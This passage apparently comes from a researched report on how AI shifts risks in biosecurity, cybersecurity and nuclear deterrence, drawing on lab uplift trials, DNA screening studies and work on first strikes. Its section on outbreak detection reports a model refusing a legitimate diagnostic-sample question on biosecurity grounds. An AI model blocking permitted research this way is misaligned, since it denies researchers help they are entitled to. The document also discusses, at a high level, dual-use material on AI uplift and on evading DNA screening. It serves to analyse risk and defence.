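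Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He favours technologies that protect people without a central authority deciding who is dangerous, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. This avoids the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom thought some inventions might require, but it helps only where an affordable defence is possible.

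Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They recommend speeding up AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and addressing specific dangers, such as systems that screen DNA orders or detect a new virus spreading. People could do this by collecting training data, developing performance tests, persuading AI companies to set aside computing power or preparing institutions to adopt the tools. They argue that a few months could be enough to put a protective tool ahead of its threat, though they don't expect to bring an important tool forward by decades.

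If a dangerous capability is due in month 24 and the defence against it in month 27, bringing the defence forward by four months turns a three-month gap into a one-month lead. If the defence were due 15 years after the danger, the same four months would shorten the exposure by only 2%. With a steady annual risk, though, both changes would prevent about the same amount of harm, since the first removes three months of exposure and the second removes four. Having the defence first matters much more when attackers would use a capability as soon as it appeared, as they might with a newly discovered software flaw.

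Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones because it requires less agreement. Anyone can build a useful tool, while a company that abandons a profitable product may lose its market to a rival. Mirror life shows that restraint can be practical when few laboratories could do the work and nobody is profiting from it.

### Objections to speeding up protective tools

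Work on protective AI could speed up AI in general and bring other dangers forward. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that this risk depends on the tool. Negotiation software contributes little to AI research. It might attract investment to the field, but it could also draw talented people away from more central work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that tools that automate research could speed up AI more, and that this harm has to be weighed against the benefit of having the tools sooner. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the harm, so people who disagree about how dangerous faster AI would be will also disagree about which tools to build.

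Companies may build the most valuable tools anyway, in which case a charity that pays for one may only replace private investment or bring the tool forward by a few weeks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise choosing tools that the market neglects, but add that even a temporary lead can matter at a critical time. The market supplies too little DNA screening, for example, because the customer who buys the DNA gets little of the benefit. The falling price of synthetic DNA left suppliers little margin to pay experts to examine suspicious orders, and the preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

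A tool can also become obsolete before it is useful, because AI models change quickly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer projects that produce results soon, and resources such as good datasets that later models can also use.

The hardest objection to answer is that one tool can serve both attack and defence. Anthropic's project on lattices produced both an attack on one family of systems and evidence that another is secure. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that tools for coordination could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could also help extortionists by making their threats more credible.

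Some tools are much more useful for protection than for attack. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. DNA suppliers could use such watermarks to recognise designs from known tools. The watermarks give attackers little help, but they can't help suppliers recognise designs from tools that don't add them.

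DNA screening also shows the limits of technology as a remedy. A company began testing screening software soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001. For most of the next 25 years, the main thing missing was a requirement to use such software, so inventing it sooner would have helped little. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, so even people working full-time on the problem do not expect complete coverage soon.

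### Whether AI could shorten the lag

AI could help governments as well as inventors. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that forecasting tools could warn of dangers earlier, and that negotiating tools could search for agreements that busy diplomats would miss. AI could also help verify a treaty by carrying out inspections that both sides trust not to leak secrets. These are proposals, and governments would first need good reason to trust the tools.

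The benefit depends on which part of the lag AI shortens. Suppose a 15-year lag consists of five years of noticing the danger, studying it and drafting rules, then ten years of agreeing on the rules and putting them into practice. If AI made the first part instant, the lag would still be ten years. At one new danger a year, ten would be waiting for rules instead of 15. Bringing the number back to 1.5 would require a total lag of 18 months. Each danger would then also go without rules for a tenth as long as before, so the world would be safer than at the slower pace.

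In the DNA case, better analysis alone would have saved little time. The advisory board had worked out the main requirements by December 2006, a little over four years after the poliovirus experiment, but most of the next two decades were spent deciding whether to impose them. To save much more time, AI would have had to help with the politics, where its effect is much harder to predict.

Governments can save some of that time by making decisions before they need them. The CIRG panel recommends designing computer systems so that engineers can quickly replace any method that fails. A government could similarly pass a law that imposes set restrictions once an AI model, or a method of making pathogens, reaches a defined level of capability. To define that level, it would have to decide how much risk to accept. Teran reports that several experts see this as an urgent gap, because researchers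 have produced many tests of what AI can do in biology without first agreeing which results would be unacceptable.

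## Attack and defence in biology and computer security

A protective technology can be ready in time and still fail, because attackers may find a cheap way round it. The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, at a given level of technology and spending. A common measure is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the balance favours the defender by three to one.

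### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

That ratio can change even if both sides only do more of what they already do. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a wall. A country that fortifies half its border gains little, because an invader can go through the other half. Fortifying the whole border costs twice as much but protects the country much more than twice as well. France never extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

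Their model of computer security works in a similar way. It concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D, with each side searching at random. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. The table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

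| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender. AI that finds flaws with little effort could move both sides down the table, through a dangerous stage and then to a safer one. The danger would be smaller if both sides' AI tools tended to find the same flaws.

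The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the defender fixes every flaw immediately. But companies keep releasing new code, and many users install updates late or never.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce this shift from attack to defence:

- An attack on a fully defended point fails.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully defend every point.
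- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find a poorly defended point.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably never reaches full coverage. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, on average two missiles out of ten get through, or 20 out of 100. Firing far more interceptors would not close the gap, because they would start to get in each other's way, so larger exchanges continue to favour the attacker.

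Some writers doubt that the balance is a property of technology. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that its effects depend mostly on strategy and geopolitics, and that even a defensive technology such as anti-ballistic missiles can be destabilising. It makes a partial exception for biotechnology. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that death rates in war do not measure the balance, so the lack of a long-run trend in them is not very reassuring. Deaths can stay low even when attacking would be easy, if both sides are too frightened to start a war.

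### Whether biology meets the conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether their conditions hold in biology depends on the kind of defence.

Vaccines and drugs mostly protect against one pathogen or a few related ones. No country could stockpile a vaccine for every pathogen that nature or a laboratory might produce, so defenders who rely on such measures will always leave gaps. A single gap is worse in biology than in software, because a contagious pathogen can spread from one release to the whole world. If attackers and defenders both put more effort into individual pathogens, attackers could keep the advantage for a long time.

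Cleaner indoor air and good masks work against many airborne pathogens at once, including unknown ones. They don't need to stop every infection to end an outbreak. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than two-thirds of transmission. If cleaner air prevents half of transmission and masks prevent 40% of the rest, each infected person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Full coverage, as the model defines it, is therefore more realistic for general defences than for vaccines.

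Biological defences are slower to install than software updates. A company can copy a software fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but every mask and air filter has to be manufactured. Masks and filters would stay useful for longer, though, because new software releases introduce new flaws, while the human lungs that this equipment protects stay much the same.

### The Active Site trial

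AI changes the balance between attack and defence partly by changing who can attack. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with only other resources, such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory.

Between June and August 2025 their organisation, Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory methods or told them which materials to use.

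Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The control group's rate was 6.6%, so the upper end is about 17%. The trial therefore could not quite exclude the gain of ten percentage points for novices that Righetti's model of bioterrorism considered.

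Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

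The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, and could learn to use AI better than people who had four hours of training. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. An early version of the AI repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines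 that didn't have one.

### Why AI helped more at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI on written and programming tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

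| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |
| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| Making a protein, first attempt (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 1 of 5 succeeded | 3 of 5 succeeded |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | Average score 5.1% | Average score 27.7% |
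| Long virology design problem (Zhang and colleagues) | Average score 58.2% | Average score 53.4% |

On the virology test, novices with AI also beat experts, who scored 22.2% using the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the long design problem, the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper, and AI's advantage disappeared. Part of AI's usual benefit may therefore come from finding and explaining the right source. AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

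Some of the gap between computer and laboratory came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks. It looked at DNA assembly, the only one of the five tasks that the AI group completed less often than the control group. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

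The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among the materials they requested, but many also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This makes the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right answer despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Advice was also not the only obstacle, since 17 of the 29 still failed.

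Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. The Active Site result is a poor guide to the strongest models of December 2026, but the improvement in advice is not enough to tell how many more novices would succeed. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, recommends running such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was under way.

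### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that experienced teams hold this knowledge and that even governments have struggled to transfer it. If she is right, an AI model that can describe every published method still lacks much of what an attacker needs.

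Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle liquids and keep samples sterile in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic skills are not rare. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

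The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet hardly anyone completed the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it.

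The disagreement therefore depends on whether a dangerous attack requires expert judgement. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route needs only basic skills. No public trial has tested that claim from start to finish, and an ethical trial would be hard to design.

AI is still a weak substitute for expert judgement in attacks that do require it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. But one-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge, so better training might improve their choices quickly.

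### Novices, experts and states

Novices matter because there are many of them, but people with more training may be able to do more with the same AI. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks about biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. METR notes that the Active Site trial covers only novices and trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

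States already have laboratories, money and trained staff. A chatbot that explains basic methods would have added little to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It might have been more useful to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had scientists and ample funds but failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents in the early 1990s.

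Specialised AI tools for designing proteins may help skilled teams more than chatbots do. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a target worked in 2022, while by 2025 the best methods succeeded about half the time. A small team that tested 100 designs at the 2022 rate had roughly a 10% chance of finding one that worked, but at the 2025 rate it needs to test only a few. The same improvement speeds up the search for medicines, and Kaelber expects these tools to deliver cures before they cause harm.

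Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in harmful ways, but that it cannot invent a wholly new virus or remove the need for specialised supplies. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose AI agents can take the first steps in operating specialised tools, which could reduce the expertise that users need.

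Defences differ in whom they stop. A government can make its own DNA, so screening commercial orders does little to hinder it. Safeguards on chatbots mainly hinder people without expertise, and may not hinder them much. Almost 90% of the people who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. General defences against disease work the same way whoever starts the outbreak.

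### Screening DNA orders

Screening software compares each DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences, and an expert examines any match. AI design tools can evade this screening by rewriting a toxin so that it should still work but no longer resembles anything on the list. AI can also help the software recognise these versions.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that their developers had recently updated to catch AI-written variants. The variants were broken into short pieces, which are harder to recognise. Two programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the shortest orders that the American policy of November 2026 requires suppliers to screen. The other two did better after further upgrades. The paper still calls for new methods, because software that looks for similar sequences could fail as design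 tools produce proteins less like natural ones.

False alarms also take up experts' time. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year and wrongly flags 1% of them. Its experts must examine 10,000 harmless orders to find perhaps one malicious customer. If AI cut that rate to 0.1%, they would have only 1,000 harmless orders to examine and could look at each one properly.

### Detecting outbreaks

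To find an unknown disease, health workers first collect samples from patients or waste water. A laboratory reads the genetic material in the samples. Software separates familiar microbes from unfamiliar ones and identifies any that are becoming more common. Experts then have to confirm the finding and persuade officials to act. AI mainly speeds up the software analysis, but it can also search news and medical reports for unusual clusters of illness.

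Earlier warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak a week sooner means starting the response with about a fifth as many infections. But AI cannot make detection a week faster if the delay comes from transporting samples or waiting for an official to decide.

Covid-19 was an early test of automated outbreak detection. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online reports, issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, but rated it only three out of five for seriousness. ProMED, a network run by human experts, followed with a more detailed warning within about half an hour. Both systems raised the alarm before most governments did.

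Safeguards against misuse can hinder this work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports how several AI models responded to a question about preparing patients' samples for a test that can identify many kinds of infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four models with freely downloadable weights answered. One question cannot show how often such refusals happen, but here the safeguard hindered a legitimate researcher and would not have stopped anyone willing to use a different model.

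### Designing and delivering vaccines

Vaccine developers use a pathogen's genetic sequence to choose a part of the pathogen that the immune system can learn to recognise. They then design a vaccine containing that part or instructions for making it, test it in animals and people, manufacture it and distribute it.

Computers can improve vaccine design. In 2023 researchers led by the Chinese technology company Baidu published LinearDesign, an algorithm that took 11 minutes to find an improved genetic sequence for a Covid-19 vaccine. In mice, vaccines designed this way produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as one designed conventionally, though the gain may not carry over to people. LinearDesign is a specialised algorithm adapted from language processing, not a general-purpose AI model.

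Design took up very little of the time needed to develop the first Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared. If AI had designed it instantly, that would have saved only two days. Years of research on related coronaviruses had made such fast design possible, so AI might save much more time with an unfamiliar pathogen.

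Most of the remaining time went on trials and building up production. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and gives only part of the answer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting that goal would save far more time than faster design, but it requires having factories and trial plans ready before the outbreak.

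Distribution can take even longer. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose of a Covid-19 vaccine.

Attackers avoid many of these delays, so faster design alone could favour them. They don't have to prove that a pathogen is safe or persuade anyone to accept it, and a contagious one makes its own copies.

### Computer security

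Attackers in computer security face even fewer physical delays, and AI has already changed what they can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear.

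Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In the example of a program with 100 flaws, if the attacker and defender each find 50, the attacker is left with 25 unfixed flaws. If early access lets the defender find and fix 90 before the attacker finds 50, the attacker is left with only five. The head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

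A head start protects only those who install the fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed about two months earlier. It disrupted roughly a third of hospital trusts in England, many of which had not installed the update. AI that is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them makes delays in updating more dangerous, because attackers can use it to turn a publicly known flaw into a working attack before slower organisations have fixed it.

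Power companies face a similar problem because their control systems often run for decades and are hard to shut down for updates. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. A longer blackout during a pandemic could stop vaccine production and spoil doses that need refrigeration.

Cyberattacks on laboratories can increase biological risk. An attacker who broke into a DNA supplier's computers might switch off its screening or make a dangerous order look harmless. One who disabled a public health laboratory could delay the discovery of an outbreak, even if the attacker only wanted a ransom and did not know an outbreak had begun.

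## Nuclear deterrence and decisions in a crisis

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so states with nuclear weapons try to prevent one by threatening to retaliate. This strategy, nuclear deterrence, depends on second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal and neither has to hurry in a crisis. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished a balance in which either side could destroy the other from one in which both could do so "no matter who strikes first", and only the second kind of balance is stable.

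The United States keeps nuclear missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these weapons, block the orders to launch them or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help an attacker do any of these.

### Finding submarines

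Researchers at the Australian National University studied whether new technology could make the oceans "transparent" within about 30 years. Their 2020 paper, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, reported that the advantages that make nuclear-armed submarines effective deterrents were likely to "evaporate".

AI would help find submarines by picking out faint signs of them in data from thousands of sensors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Software could combine data from sonar, magnetic instruments that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar used to look for slight wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could cover areas the other sensors miss.

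Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with a lot of distortion. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing themselves.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes a trade-off in sonar detection that better software cannot remove. Sonar software needs a threshold for how faint a sound can be and still count as a possible submarine. A lower threshold catches more submarines but also sets off more false alarms, and an enemy can add to these with jamming and decoys.

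Stefanick also expects new sensors to protect submarines more than they threaten them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near home that ships, aircraft and mines can defend. Both countries can install and maintain sensors there much more easily than the United States can. American submarines don't need such protection, because they have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. He concludes that all three fleets are likely to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

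More recent work supports him. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only one could improve detection: using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. He expects the improvement to be gradual and a threat to missile submarines to be highly unlikely in the coming decades.

The Cold War gives some reason for caution about these forecasts, which concern capabilities that navies keep secret. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, the United States still could not have destroyed the whole Soviet force at once.

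### Mobile launchers and missile defence

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and countries display the trucks in parades, so their appearance is well known. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes an American research effort to use AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

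But a truck carrying a launcher can drive away before a weapon arrives. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to identify the truck in an image, and a missile needs another 20 minutes to reach it. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI made the analysis instant, the area would shrink to about 1,300 square kilometres. That would help the attacker a lot, but a truck that could drive twice as fast would restore the original area.

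Defenders also have cheaper options, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys and moving launchers at night or under cloud. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* finds that countries can easily protect their launchers today with simple changes in how they operate them, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that an attacker failed to destroy. Missiles travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, and interceptors have less than 30 minutes to stop those flying between the United States and Russia or China. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but decoys are often cheaper than interceptors, and a rival could disguise its missile tests to mislead the software that learns from them. According to a figure Winter-Levy cites, the United States could spend $3.5 trillion over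 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

An attack on command systems might instead delay retaliation. AI-assisted hacking is probably the most plausible way to do this, and the hardest to assess from outside. Attackers could not safely rehearse, because an intrusion into the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Cutting communications might not be enough to hold back retaliation. For example, British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed.

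A disarming first strike has to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at about the same time. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines and a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 22% chance of destroying them all. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker's odds would be better if the successes tended to occur together, but then a single unexpected countermeasure could also save many weapons.

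### Whether a large lead in AI would change this

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country far ahead in AI might be able to disarm a rival. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers better detection alongside precision strikes, missile defence and attacks on command systems. Considering them together is useful because moderate gains in several areas could add up. For example, missile defence that could stop five warheads would be of little use against 300 but valuable against the few that survived a first strike.

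Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could upset their conclusion. They think the outcome depends on whether one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. A huge network of ocean sensors would take years to build, and rivals would notice it. But they might not notice better software for analysing existing satellite data, so they might not know they needed new countermeasures.

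Even then, a president would have to order a massive nuclear attack relying on an AI system that nobody could test under real conditions. The attacker would also need time to change its plans and train its forces. These obstacles would slow a government down much more than they would slow development of the software.

Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. Some argue that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would change little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", long a part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If they are right, AI could make a first strike more tempting well before it could help destroy all the weapons that might be used in retaliation.

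### When a state only fears that it is vulnerable

A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike will act on that doubt even if it is mistaken. Suppose a state has 300 warheads, expects 20% of them to survive a first strike, and believes those 60 are just enough to deter one. If it comes to fear that a rival's AI has lowered the survival rate to 10%, it will think it needs 600 warheads. The rival then sees 300 new warheads that could also be used in a first strike, which gives it a reason to build more of its own.

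*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) warns that if AI threatens states' ability to retaliate, they will take high-risk steps to preserve it. Building warheads takes years, but other responses are quicker and in some ways more dangerous. A state can adopt launch on warning, or let lower-ranking commanders decide to fire in case its leaders die. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) adds that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems may cut the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack. Each of these measures makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

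The same fear can also lead a state to automate more of its own system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that is confident in its second strike can do without a fast but unreliable warning system, while North Korea or Pakistan might find one more tempting. Better American tools for finding launchers could therefore increase the risk of an accident in a country the United States did not intend to attack.

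### Why most alarms would still be false

AI could make warning systems more accurate. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors.

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, such as fires, rocket tests and reflected sunlight, and wrongly reports one of them as an attack. Suppose also that it would catch any real attack, and that one occurs on average once every 2,000 years, roughly the rate implied by Ord's guess about full-scale nuclear war. The detector would be right 99.99% of the time, yet it would give about 2,000 false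 alarms for every real attack.

| Warning system | False alarms per real attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| AI makes false alarms ten times rarer | 200 | 0.5% |
| A separate detector also has to agree, and repeats 1% of the remaining false alarms | 2 | 33% |
| The second detector shares the first one's AI model and repeats half of them | 100 | 1% |

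A second detector helps greatly if it makes different mistakes from the first. If data from both detectors pass through the same AI model, or through two models trained on the same simulated attacks, one error can look like two independent confirmations. Simulated training data is hard to avoid because there are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from.

An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack this week has risen to 1%. With one false alarm a year, an alarm this week has about a 34% chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to 84%. A leader who would retaliate at 34% is much less likely to retaliate by mistake with the new system. But a leader who would retaliate only if an attack seemed more likely than not would have dismissed the old system's false alarms, and might now act on one. Reducing false alarms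 is still worthwhile, as long as it doesn't make leaders more willing to retaliate.

The calculation also shows why detecting a launch is different from recognising an attack. Agahi points out that recognising an attack requires political and military context, which Petrov used in 1983 and an AI system may lack.

### Trust, time and errors that are hard to explain

People tend to trust machines too readily, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. People with the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its mistaken advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

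Nuclear warning is an especially difficult case because an operator might work for years without seeing the AI make an important mistake, and then have a few minutes to recognise the first one. In a non-nuclear case in 2003, American Patriot missile crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results.

Too little trust can also be dangerous, because officers may ignore an AI tool that correctly recognises a false alarm. Horowitz expects militaries to trust new AI too much at first and then too little, perhaps after an accident, before they learn from experience how much to trust it. He suggests that slight distrust of a good warning system may be useful because it encourages people to keep checking.

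If AI shortens the analysis from seven minutes to two, the president has five more minutes to think, unless commanders have come to expect an answer five minutes earlier. A large model's mistake may also take longer to diagnose than a sensor's. Engineers can check whether sunlight was shining into a satellite's camera, but they may have no quick way to find out why a model produced a confident warning from thousands of signals.

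Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the greatest danger may lie outside the launch system. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) warns that AI could speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe. For example, an intelligence summary might leave out the one report suggesting that an enemy's troop movement was an exercise. The president could then make the decision personally but base it on misleading information.

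### Language models in simulated crises

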